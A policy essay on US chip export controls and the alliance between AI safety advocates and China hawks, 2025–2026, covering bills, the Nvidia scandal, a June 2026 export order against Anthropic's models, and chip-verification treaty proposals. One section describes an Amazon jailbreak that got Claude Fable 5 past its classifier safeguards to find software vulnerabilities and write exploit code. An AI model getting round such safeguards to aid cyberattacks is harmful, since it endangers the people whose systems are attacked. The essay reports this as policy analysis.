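*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, answers the claims about Huawei and research money. Like Feith, Allen points out that China came to dominate solar panels without any American controls to provoke it. Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, had more than 800 people working to replace American equipment in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. Allen concedes that American controls, starting with the 2018 restrictions on the telecoms company ZTE, made China want self-sufficiency more, but wanting it is not enough to achieve it. In 2019 Huawei had a 7-nanometre AI chip, made by TSMC, a year before Nvidia sold one, but the 2020 controls then cut Huawei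 off from TSMC.

Allen also imagines the United States selling China nuclear submarines. American shipyards would earn money and Chinese ones might lose orders, but China would copy the submarines and keep building its own. The example shows that the promoters' reasoning cannot hold for every technology, but it is less conclusive about chips, because a buyer who takes an H20 apart still lacks the machines to make another.

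A simpler problem with the argument about research money in 2025 was that a company gains little from another customer when it can already sell everything it makes. Huang told investors that "everything's sold out", according to MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*.

The dispute also depends on how soon very powerful AI will arrive, because withholding chips achieves little if such AI is far off. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* contrasts a sprint to artificial general intelligence with a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and favours preparing for the marathon.

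Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives while the controls are still holding China back. Let *B* be what the United States would then gain from having withheld chips, and *C* what it would lose in sales and influence if superintelligence came later. Withholding chips is the better bet if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *B* is ten times *C*, *p* has to exceed only 1/11, or about 9%. At that ratio, an export promoter has to think imminent superintelligence is very unlikely, not just less likely than not, or doubt that the controls hold China back much.

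### Twenty signatures

After the H20 reversal, members of Congress from both parties protested separately. John Moolenaar objected on 18 July and asked for a briefing, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). On 28 July, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office, announced a letter from five senior Democrats. Raja Krishnamoorthi and another House Democrat wrote to Lutnick the same day, objecting to the use of the controls as a bargaining chip.

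ARI also released a letter that day, signed by 20 former officials and policy experts. The list of signatories is better evidence of coordination than the shared date, because trade talks between American and Chinese negotiators in Stockholm gave everyone the same deadline. Carson signed, as did Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who both write about governing very powerful AI. The other signatories included Pottinger, David Feith, who had left Trump's National Security Council that spring, and analysts from two hawkish think tanks, the Hudson Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

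Another signatory, Oren Cass, runs American Compass, a conservative group that wants to rebuild American industry. He was mainly angry with business. Cass says that American executives who gave China their technology in return for a foothold there "were duped" (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*).

The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), objects to the sales on the grounds that the H20 would power the next generation of Chinese AI, producing it would use up components that American buyers needed, the Chinese military would benefit, and the reversal would weaken the credibility of other controls. The letter does not mention losing control of AI or gaining time for safety research. It praises the April restriction and asks Lutnick to stand by it, so a Republican could agree without condemning the administration's whole record.

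These reasons may have been sincere. Carson had been under secretary of the Army and had good reason to care about China's armed forces. But the signatories used only arguments that none of them disputed, as people do in an incompletely theorised agreement.

They also seem to have divided the work. The letter's first footnote cites a technical analysis of the H20 that Fist co-wrote for the Institute for Progress in April. Former officials such as Pottinger gave the argument credibility with Republicans. Open Philanthropy had funded both the Institute for Progress and CNAS, where another signatory, Liza Tobin, was affiliated. That funding helps explain why Washington had people who could analyse a chip's memory bandwidth. The hawks already opposed selling advanced technology to China, so the funding does not explain why they signed.

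Anthropic did not sign. That July it praised much of the administration's AI Action Plan but publicly objected to the H20 decision.

### Three bills and the H200

Supporters of the controls put their hopes in three bills because a law, unlike a letter, could bind the administration.

| | What it would do | Leading senators | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIN AI Act** | Make chip sellers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern | Jim Banks (Republican) | Passed by the Senate in its defence bill, but left out of the final one |
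| **Chip Security Act** | Require checks that exported chips stay where the government has authorised them to be | Tom Cotton (Republican) | Passed by neither chamber |
| **SAFE CHIPS Act** | For 30 months, bar sales to China of AI chips better than those it could already buy | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Chris Coons (Democrat) | Passed by neither chamber |

The GAIN AI Act came closest to becoming law. On 9 September Carson and Cass (2025) urged Congress to keep it in the annual defence bill and described it as a way to let American companies, universities and start-ups buy chips first. That autumn, in the week Trump met Xi Jinping, a wider coalition repeated the request. It included many of the July signatories and Chris McGuire, who had helped design the 2022 rule.

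Carson defended the bill by arguing that American laboratories should get the chips first if Americans want them to develop the best AI. This argument is awkward for a safety advocate because more chips would speed those laboratories up. Phenomenal World puts the 2025 capital spending of four large American technology companies at $320 billion and China's expected spending on AI at $98 billion. The $16 billion of H20s that Chinese companies had ordered equals 5% of the American figure and 16% of the Chinese one. The two totals do not measure quite the same thing, so the comparison is rough, but diverting the chips to American companies would probably slow China by a larger proportion than it would speed up the United States.

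Nvidia denied that H20 sales reduced the supply for anyone else. The claim was plausible for chips already in its warehouses, but new H20s would need some of the same memory and factory capacity as its other products.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) opposed the bill, calling it an "unprecedented expansion" of export controls with requirements that would be impossible to meet. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that it would revive key parts of the Diffusion Framework. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still included the measure in the version of the defence bill it passed on 9 October. The House version did not contain it, and Congress left it out of the final text, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected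 to make it* had predicted.

On 4 December Ricketts, Coons, Cotton and other senators introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would have stopped the administration from loosening the controls further until the middle of 2028. Four days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25% of the money going to the United States. Boak reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits (*Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*, 2025).

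The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the threshold. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory, so it was the kind of chip the Bureau wrote its formula to stop. When he announced the decision, Trump (2025) complained that Biden had made companies build "degraded" products that nobody wanted, although Chinese companies had ordered billions of dollars' worth of them.

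By then, several Republican hawks had opposed Trump's policy. The Jerusalem Post described the SAFE CHIPS Act as a rare effort, led partly by his own party, to restrain him. But the hawks criticised particular decisions and seldom Trump himself, and they did not block the defence bill when the GAIN AI Act was dropped from it. Other Republicans agreed with the administration. Representative Alford of Missouri wrote to Lutnick that the Diffusion Framework "would have helped China win the AI race" (Alford 2025).

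Safety groups therefore still had partners on the right and worked with them more openly than before, but together they could not stop the loosening. Opposing it was an easy test of their agreement, because selling chips to China threatened what both groups wanted and neither had to compromise. It was harder for Republican hawks, who had to oppose a president of their own party.

### Arguing from a hawk's premises

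Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter under his first name, believes that nobody should build superintelligence soon. Yet the day after the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Framework, he published *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025), which set out what the United States should do if its goal was to beat China.

Sacks had argued that the country that spreads its technology fastest and builds the largest network of partners will win, and that almost 200 pages of regulation stood in the way. Zvi answered that the race that matters is the one to superintelligence, and that its outcome depends on who has the chips. He argued that selling chips to customers does not secure their loyalty, because they can easily swap one AI model for another. He questioned the value of a lead in making chips if the United States could protect it only by giving rivals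 the use of them. He also doubted that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which wanted many of the chips, were dependable allies.

Zvi accepted that market share matters more if superintelligence is not close. But he noted that Sacks had endorsed forecasts of artificial general intelligence within Trump's term. Anyone who believes those forecasts has little reason to measure success by chip sales. In August Sacks resolved this conflict by writing that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

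Zvi began his post by complaining that the government was set on losing the race in the name of winning it, and that it should at least "try and actually win it". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, found this bizarre. He thought it was an example of a common mistake among safety advocates, which he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". They see that other people's assumptions lead to a bad outcome, and become impatient when those people don't reach it. Ngo had felt the same irritation at shopkeepers who charge less than the market price out of kindness, and he sometimes wants to explain economics to them even though their mistake does good.

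Ngo asked why someone who dislikes the race should correct American officials if they were undermining their own effort to win it. The idea reminded him of the joke about an engineer condemned to the guillotine who sees the blade stick and offers to explain the fault. He thought that urging the government to win was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation.

A user called orthonormal defended Zvi. Zvi was writing for people who want the United States to build superintelligence fast, before China does, but who oppose rules that would make it harder for China to catch up. He doesn't have to share their goal to show them that it implies support for such rules, much as an atheist can tell a Christian what the Bible requires. He also believes that nobody should build superintelligence soon, and thinks this is another reason to support such rules.

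This means Zvi was not being inconsistent, and he was not deceiving anyone, because he had stated his own view in the post. The method also has the advantage that it can persuade a hawk on one policy without first settling whether AI might kill everyone. But it does not answer Ngo's practical worry. Readers may become more confident in X after seeing an opponent of X argue from it so fluently. X also supports policies other than export controls. Zvi's post recommends easier permits for power stations and more skilled immigration, partly to help American AI lead, and both would tend to bring superintelligence closer.

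Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, questioned whether someone with Zvi's beliefs should want the controls at all. Ruthenis welcomed American mistakes that slowed American AI, and thought it might help if chips went to countries that would use them less well or for other purposes. To Ruthenis, three more years before artificial general intelligence seemed better than a lead for companies that might be somewhat more careful. But Ruthenis conceded that keeping chips in Western hands would make it easier to ban dangerous research later. That is probably the strongest reason for an opponent of superintelligence to support export controls, but Zvi did not rely on it in his post.

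ARI's letter went further than Zvi's post because it was unconditional. Its signatories wrote in their own names that the United States should keep its technological edge, and a reader cannot tell which of them would also accept limits on American AI. Leaving that unclear probably made it easier to collect 20 signatures, but a senator who supported the GAIN AI Act so that American laboratories could build the best AI might feel misled if the same group later asked for a law to slow those laboratories down.

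### Accused of helping both sides

Some conservatives thought safety advocates were the ones helping China. Erwin, of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, compared them in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* to Cold War "hippies" who wanted the United States to destroy its own nuclear weapons. He argued that licensing schemes and safety rules would delay American companies while Huawei and other Chinese firms moved ahead. He blamed the influence of donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, who had paid for think tanks and for policy fellows in Washington.

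Erwin was right that many effective altruists would accept slower American progress for the sake of safety, and that Moskovitz's money had reached many institutions. But Erwin's article does not discuss chip exports. In 2025 Moskovitz's foundation was funding some of the people who most wanted to keep Nvidia's chips out of China, while the administration that Erwin praised was arranging to sell them. The foundation's funding is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists want China to win.

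Industry figures attacked both halves of the alliance. Phenomenal World reports that Huang drew heavy criticism for calling China hawks unpatriotic. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it.

Ngo's complaint was nearly the reverse of Erwin's. He thought safety advocates were doing too much to help the United States race. It was hard to satisfy both critics. Carson could cite his joint letters with Pottinger and Feith as proof that he did not want China to win, but those letters called for an American lead. They made no case for cooperation with China, which Ngo had found missing from Zvi's post.

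## 2026: Congress, the Nvidia scandal and controls on American AI models

Supporters of the chip controls ended 2025 without a law because Congress had kept the GAIN AI Act out of its defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. A year later Nvidia was losing, and on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed that three chip bills could be added to the new defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval they needed.

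Between those two Decembers, the government also used export-control law against Anthropic, an American AI company that had been asking for tighter chip controls since early 2025.

### What the bills would do

The most prominent of the three is the AI OVERWATCH Act, led by Senator Jim Banks. For at least 18 months, it would ban the sale of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern. The administration already does not allow such sales, and in his press release *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks presents the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law. Republicans can therefore vote for it without criticising the president.

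The bill would mainly change who decides which chips China may buy. It does not reverse the sale of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. The Commerce Department could still license weaker chips one sale at a time, but it would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, take up factory capacity or help anyone get unauthorised remote access. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence, according to Faisal.

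The AI OVERWATCH Act is a retreat from the SAFE CHIPS Act of 2025, which would have frozen the controls before the H200 was approved for sale and kept them frozen until the middle of 2028. If Congress passes the AI OVERWATCH Act this month, its 18 months of restrictions will end at about the same time, but they will allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. The difference matters less now that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, where the government had already discouraged laboratories from buying them.

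To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips abroad. Nvidia has begun requiring some of this itself. On 30 November it announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install software that can track processors for American audits.

The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment for China, and give them 150 days to align their rules with America's. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist. Negotiators have already softened the section on servicing, which might have imposed a ban but now requires American permission. Of all the bills, this one is closest to what Khan and Flynn proposed at CSET in 2020, but it sets a deadline for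 the allies' agreement, which Khan and Flynn treated as a condition of their plan.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule already addresses part of this problem. The bill is not among the three that Scott approved, though the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes some language on remote access.

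### From April to December

Support for these bills was building long before the scandal. On 21 April, Inside AI Policy's *China hawks rally behind House action on tougher export controls* (2026) reported on the hawks' campaign. Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news article that his office reposted, reports that by July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of the OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security bills with significant bipartisan support. It says all three had also entered the Senate's "manager's amendment", a package of changes that senior senators add to a bill together. The article names Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren as the leaders of the effort and calls the amendment a big win for China hawks.

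In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) described the July amendment as a new escalation. The amendment was still far from becoming law. The White House had not taken a public position on the bills, much of the technology industry opposed them, and Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

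The scandal probably helped overcome the remaining resistance. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Congress was developing a consensus on limiting chip exports to China. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) found many Republicans signalling support for tighter rules. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not publicly backed the bills until the day of his hearing with Jensen Huang.

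On 4 December the bills were still not law. Congressional leaders were expected to publish the final defence bill within days, and the GAIN AI Act had been dropped at that stage the year before. But the president was in a weaker position to object this time. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested he might have to bargain.

### The allegations around Jensen Huang

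In early November, news outlets reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted ones. Jensen Huang stepped down, but Trump intervened and Nvidia reinstated him later that month. Trump has acknowledged that he acted partly out of worry about the falling stock market.

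House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Nvidia's general counsel contradicted him in testimony the next day, and Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The table separates the claims, using AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) and Reuters.

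| Allegation | Denial | What Jensen Huang acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang spied for China | Beijing says she is not a spy. Jensen Huang does not believe she is one and says he gave her no sensitive information | He had an affair with her and did not report it to Nvidia's board or the government |
| Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing | Megaspeed obstructed some of Nvidia's inspections. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 and is still investigating, but has found no proof of smuggling |
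| Nvidia knowingly let restricted chips reach China | Huang says Nvidia obeyed every export rule and never diverted chips on purpose | Smugglers have taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China |

The last of these admissions matters most for the policy. Nvidia had long denied that its best chips were reaching China in this way, though outside researchers were convinced they were well before Huang admitted it. Huang blamed the length of the supply chain, telling senators that the chips leaked "from our customers' customers' customer".

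He also said he had known since 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nothing made public by 3 December proved that the affair had influenced a sale, and the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed.

The scandal spread to the Commerce Department. Lawmakers criticised Howard Lutnick, whose confirmation several safety groups had supported, for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist and for his department's oversight of Nvidia. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee authorised a subpoena in case Huang does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

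### The reasons lawmakers gave

Scott opened the hearing with national security and the race with China. He warned that there will be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and said that profit will never come before patriotism (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Banks put more emphasis on the military in his July release, predicting that the winner of the AI race will determine "global military superiority". Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, connect the loopholes in the controls with economic prosperity as well as the race.

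Warren said the main questions were how Huang had spent years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and why the government had let him.

Neither Scott's opening statement nor Banks's release mentions AI escaping human control. Warren came closer when she said that the country needed to rein in unlimited development of AI. But she immediately added that "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. This is a clear example of what Sunstein described, because Warren named the question on which her colleagues disagreed, set it aside, and moved to a narrower point that all of them could accept.

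The silence about catastrophe is weak evidence about who influenced the bills, because safety advocates had also left the subject out when they addressed Congress. When the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it as a win for "U.S. economic competitiveness and national security", as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports. If advocates use the hawks' arguments, lawmakers will sound like hawks whether or not they have listened to the advocates.

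The scandal raised a new question in a debate that had mostly been about what China would do with the chips. Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Safety advocates ask nearly the same question about the companies that build AI models. They are worried about recklessness rather than loyalty, which was Scott's concern, so the resemblance may have no practical effect. But a senator who has concluded that Nvidia cannot police itself has less reason to assume that an AI laboratory can.

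### The June order against Anthropic

Six months before the hearing, the Commerce Department had shown that export controls could also apply to an AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same system. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

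On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. It could do this under export-control law, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

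According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a report by Amazon researchers had prompted the directive. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

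Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. If these tests are right, the order did not keep foreign users from getting the help that the jailbreak had made available, since they could get it from a Chinese model.

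Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, though it did review the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. An official could also have reasoned that one small jailbreak might lead to a larger one. Underneath its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same system as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

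The dispute was partly about how much a single jailbreak proves. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, which leaves a wide safety margin that a jailbreak must get through before it reaches anything harmful. Anthropic judged that Amazon's discovery fell within that margin. The most serious kind of jailbreak is a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

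Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. The government had no such agreed scale in June, which may help explain why it reacted so strongly.

### How access came back

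Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick wrote in a letter, quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

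The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which is odd from a safety point of view but makes sense if the main concern was who the users were, since the first people to regain Mythos 5 worked for approved American organisations. The June order restricted users instead of harmful uses, but Anthropic could not sort its users, so the order effectively took a product off the market. Although the order was the kind of control that China hawks favour, the government lifted it after Anthropic made the product harder to misuse, a fix that a safety regulator might ask for. The government did not publicly demand nationality checks.

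The government kept some influence after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos 5. It also promised to give the government early access to important new models, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside compute for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

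The law firm Greenberg Traurig saw the order as an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and advised AI developers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) calls the order the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. The 2020 rule on software for analysing satellite images technically came earlier, and Biden's Diffusion Framework would have covered the most powerful closed models if Trump had not withdrawn it. But neither had forced a company to take a widely used product offline.

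### Objections to the order

Anthropic obeyed immediately and objected publicly the same evening. It argued that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

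Dario Amodei had proposed such a power the same month, with independent testers deciding whether a risk was unacceptable. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration used "exactly that authority" on his company a few days later. This is only partly true, because the order blocked a release but came without a statute, a published standard or independent testers. Anthropic's position was therefore consistent, though it also suited the company's business.

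Graylin and Rosenwasser object to the policy itself, arguing that the order showed foreign customers they could lose access to American AI overnight. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised access without borders, and a Japanese laboratory promised customers frontier abilities "without the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have started building its model before the order, so the order probably affected the advertising more than the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have other causes, since the order lasted only 18 days.

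Their argument about staff is better, though overstated. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, and from this they conclude that the order locked most of the engineers out of their own models. Many people born abroad have become citizens, and the order did not apply to them. But locking out even a much smaller number would disrupt the research that is supposed to keep the United States ahead. Hawks who want a lasting lead have as much reason to worry about this as Anthropic does.

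Hawks in Congress kept focusing on hardware. Banks's release, which came two weeks after the order ended, is entirely about chips, and none of the four bills sets rules for releasing a model. The hawks may have been content to leave models to the administration. David Feith had told senators in June that Mythos showed what AI could do in cyberattacks, a view that could justify keeping Mythos from foreigners.

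The order was the first time that export controls, which both groups had supported, hurt one of their supporters. The groups still agreed on chips afterwards, but the test was mild. The government reversed the order in less than three weeks, before Anthropic had to choose between accepting a permanent licence requirement and turning against export controls in general. Anthropic could also reconcile its two positions, because keeping chips from China and regulating models at home are separate policies that need separate laws.

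### Rules for American developers

The United States had almost no binding federal rules for frontier AI when the order arrived. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order creating a 30-day review of new models' cyber abilities before release. The review is voluntary, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the executive order disclaims any licensing. That may be why officials who wanted to stop a release used export controls, a power they already had.

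Supporters of the chip controls wanted very different things at home.

| | On chips for China | On AI developers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Tighter controls | A legal power to block unsafe releases, and binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers |
| **Elizabeth Warren** | Backs all three bills | Wants to rein in unlimited development and promises to fight for this in the next Congress |
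| **Tim Scott** | Allowed the three bills into the defence bill | Praises innovators and the free market, and says that sitting out the race is "not an option" |
| **Jim Banks** | Leads the AI OVERWATCH Act | Would have the Commerce Department write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" |

Scott and Banks were speaking about chips, and either might accept some safety rules if a colleague proposed them. But the part of the AI OVERWATCH Act that deals with American AI calls for a plan to win. This suggests that safety advocates and China hawks agree on hardware and not much else. Warren sides with safety advocates on both chips and rules for American AI, but she wanted to restrain large companies long before chips became a concern.

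Safety advocates had more success in the states. California's law on frontier AI safety came into force in January 2026, New York's takes effect in 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed a bill in May. Democrats govern all three states, while the chip bills needed the support of Republican chairmen and a Republican Speaker. Safety advocates have therefore relied on one coalition for chip controls and another for domestic AI rules.

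Hawks usually object to domestic rules on the grounds that China will not accept similar ones, so the United States would only slow itself down. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already regulates AI. Every public AI service there must pass a security assessment before launch, and more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. They are right that these rules did not stop Chinese companies from advancing quickly. The rules are weaker evidence that Beijing would slow down for safety, because much of the review concerns political content.

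A compulsory 30-day review would use up at most a tenth of the American lead if that lead is about ten months, as Epoch's chip figures suggest when both countries share better algorithms. The real loss would be smaller, because a company can keep working on its next model while it waits. A hawk might still refuse to give up a month, but time for this kind of testing was a large part of why most safety advocates wanted a lead.

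## 2023 to 2026: supporters of the controls and agreement with China

American rules can give an American developer time to test a model, but they do not bind developers in China. Safety advocates who wanted both countries to hold back needed some kind of agreement with Beijing, but many of them also supported the export controls, which Beijing resented. They had several theories of how the controls could be compatible with an agreement, though critics thought the two were incompatible.

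### Four views of controls and agreement

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want the United States to secure its lead first and then negotiate from strength. In their plans, China accepts terms once it sees that it cannot win. Anthropic returned to this idea in May 2026 in the paper *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*. Liang and Hu (2026) write in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* that, in the paper's better scenario, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules.

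On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler doubts that China would accept such terms. The Chinese government teaches that foreign powers exploited the country for a century, from the First Opium War to 1949, because it was technologically backward, and it is determined never to be in that position again. It has also seen China catch up in one industry after another since 1990. Alesziegler therefore expects either a continuing race, perhaps with a few agreed rules, or the same limit on AI for both countries.

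Other supporters see the controls as groundwork for a treaty, because a government that knows where the chips are can check a promise not to train dangerous models. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has worked out a version of this idea. So has the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it.

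*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes pursuing controls and dialogue with China at the same time, through different institutions. Sihao Huang of RAND also wanted to combine the two, and the Biden administration tried to.

Paul Triolo, Sebastian Mallaby and Zilan Qian think the controls damage the trust that an agreement needs. Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argues in The Cairo Review that "adherents to the compute governance model" pushed for the measures that began with the sweeping, unilateral rule of October 2022. If he is right, Chinese officials first encountered compute governance as a way to hold their country back, and anyone who now proposes counting chips for a treaty would have to overcome that impression.

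Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, hosted a 2026 podcast episode with "Chip Bans Aren't Working" in its title. On the Council on Foreign Relations programme, he suggested that in two or three years the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might be a model for negotiating AI safety. Under that treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons accept inspections and may receive help with nuclear power. The chip controls offer China no such exchange, because a Chinese company cannot qualify to buy a Blackwell chip by taking safety measures.

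### Treaties that depend on counting chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a plan that begins with national laws requiring developers to report large training runs and submit to tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that each country's laws met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with a certified system could import advanced chips.

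The current controls depend on where a buyer has its headquarters. Under Belfield's agreement, China could regain access to chips by regulating its developers and admitting monitors, and an American ally that refused to do the same would lose access.

The agreement would develop in four stages. First, every advanced chip would get a unique number and a registry entry. Governments would then record each change of owner and carry out random audits to check whether the chips were at their registered locations. Next, manufacturers would build monitoring features into the chips. In the last stage, the agreement would support the Agency's wider inspections.

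Belfield describes a proposal for auditing data centres by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not solve its puzzle in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so a company could accept the check without revealing its methods.

Belfield thinks chips should be easier to control than nuclear materials. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the international list of nuclear-related exports, while many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three. But the plan assumes that the best AI will keep needing huge amounts of compute. Much better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken the plan. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

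MIRI wants to move faster and go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. Most of the draft's mechanisms concern chips.

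| Subject | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| **Training** | No new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring |
| **Existing chips** | Governments find them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections, and bring them together in monitored facilities |
| **New chips** | Governments track them from the factory so that nobody can divert them |
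| **Small collections** | Nobody may keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility |
| **Use** | Inspectors with physical access check whether chips are training new models or running old ones. On-chip mechanisms take over some of this work once they are hard enough to tamper with |
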